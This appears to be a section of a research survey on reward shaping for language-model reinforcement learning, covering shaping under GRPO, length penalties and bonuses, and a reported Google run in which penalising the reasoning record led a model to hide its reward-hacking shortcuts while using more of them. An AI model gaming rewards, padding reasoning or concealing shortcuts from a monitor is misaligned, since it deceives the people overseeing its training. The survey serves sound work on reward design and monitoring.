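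*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) rewards a step only for an increase in the model's confidence in the correct answer beyond its highest level so far. If confidence goes from 0.3 to 0.6, back to 0.3 and up to 0.6 again, rewarding every improvement gives 0.6 in total, while this rule gives 0.3. The model therefore can't collect extra reward by losing and regaining the same progress, as the bicycle agent did by riding in loops. The rule doesn't penalise a later step that ruins a good solution, so the reward for the final answer has to do that.

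### When shaping cancels out within a group

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) applies potential-based shaping to language models under the usual conditions that the shaping uses the same discount as the return and the final potential is zero. Every attempt at a problem then receives the same total shaping reward. If GRPO compares only the attempts' total rewards, subtracting the group average removes the shaping, so shaping cannot help when every attempt in the group fails.

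*Tev* therefore keeps the final potential, so that a failed attempt earns more if it came closer to completing the task. This can change which policy is best. Suppose policy A succeeds in 20 per cent of attempts and gets 90 per cent of the way in the others, while policy B succeeds in 30 per cent and gets 40 per cent of the way in the others. If success earns 1 and every attempt, successful or not, also earns up to 0.5 for progress, A averages 0.66 and B averages 0.59, even though B succeeds more often. The designer could make B score higher than A by lowering the maximum progress reward below about 0.29.

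A low weight on the progress reward gives less protection when every attempt in a group fails. GRPO usually divides the differences in reward within a group by their spread, so the weight cancels out and the model is trained only on progress. *Tev* describes this as safe only because its reward measures exact progress towards a known target. With a learned score, the model could be training entirely on the score's errors.

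*TRACE* (2026) gives separate credit at each tool call and combines this credit with the reward for the final result, without training a process reward model.

Some papers claim the invariance guarantee without setting the final potential to zero, as in the capacitor-placing example. *Learning to Present* (2026) trains an agent to make slides and rewards each change in their quality, plus a separate reward for the action. The quality of the finished slides therefore stays in the return. The designer may want this, but then that quality is part of the task reward. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) has the same problem, because its differences add up to a score for the finished response.

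### Penalties and bonuses for length

Long answers take more computing time, so designers often penalise length directly. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compared subtracting a length term from the task reward with multiplying the task reward by a length term. Subtraction reduced the task reward at every weight tested, while it improved steadily with multiplication.

Subtracting a length penalty from the reward can make guessing score higher than careful reasoning. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Careful reasoning takes 8,000 tokens and is right 90 per cent of the time, while a guess takes 500 tokens and is right 40 per cent of the time. If 0.1 is subtracted per thousand tokens, reasoning averages 0.10 and guessing 0.35. If the reward is instead divided by 1 plus 0.1 per thousand tokens, the averages are 0.50 and 0.38. With division, a wrong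 answer earns zero at any length, so shortening it gains nothing.

As with the safety weight in the Goal task, scaling the reward by length works as intended only if the reward is never negative. If a wrong answer earned −1, dividing by the length factor would give −0.56 for 8,000 tokens and −0.95 for 500, so the model would earn more by making its wrong answers longer.

*Beyond Token Length* (2025) penalises steps beyond a target number and gives no bonus for a short wrong answer. Training still has to stop once answers stop getting shorter, because continuing causes problems. *SHAPE* (2026) uses potential-based shaping with a length-dependent discount to discourage reasoning that gets longer without making progress. This gives control over length but loses the invariance guarantee unless the return uses the same discount.

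Rewarding longer reasoning can also fail. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) gave a bonus for longer reasoning about charts, and the model sometimes padded its reasoning with generic instructions, such as to gather all the data. The paper warns that training may never recover from this. Its remedy is to introduce the bonus gradually, with half of it available from 100 tokens. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a similar risk that models insert transition words and logical markers that make the text look like careful reasoning.

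### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

The arithmetic of sums, differences and early endings is the same for a language model as for a robot, but a language model's state includes everything it has written. When a robot returns to the same position, a potential based only on distance has the same value on the tenth visit as on the first. A language model that repeats a sentence is in a new state, and a good process reward model could detect the repetition.

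Researchers can also easily restart a language model from any point in an answer, as Gao and colleagues did eight times for each step. A physical robot cannot easily repeat an attempt from the middle of a fall. However, Safety Gymnasium measures the distance to the goal exactly, while a process reward model only estimates whether a step is good. Training can push the language model towards text on which those estimates are wrong.

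Neither Gao and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues included a separate safety cost. Their experiments show how step scores affect accuracy and length, but not how much safety a model would give up for a higher score.

### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Unlike the robots in earlier sections, language models also have a written record of their reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this record. A shortcut here is a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended.

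Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

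A penalty on the reasoning can produce this result even if it is large enough to make mentioned shortcuts earn less than honest attempts. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average, a shortcut earns 1, and mentioning the shortcut in the reasoning subtracts 0.7. A mentioned shortcut then earns 0.3, less than an honest attempt, but an unmentioned one still earns 1.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the decline. The evidence comes from a small run outside any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

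Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen far fewer references to shortcuts and might have concluded that the penalty was working. Google detected the increase because it also examined the solutions.
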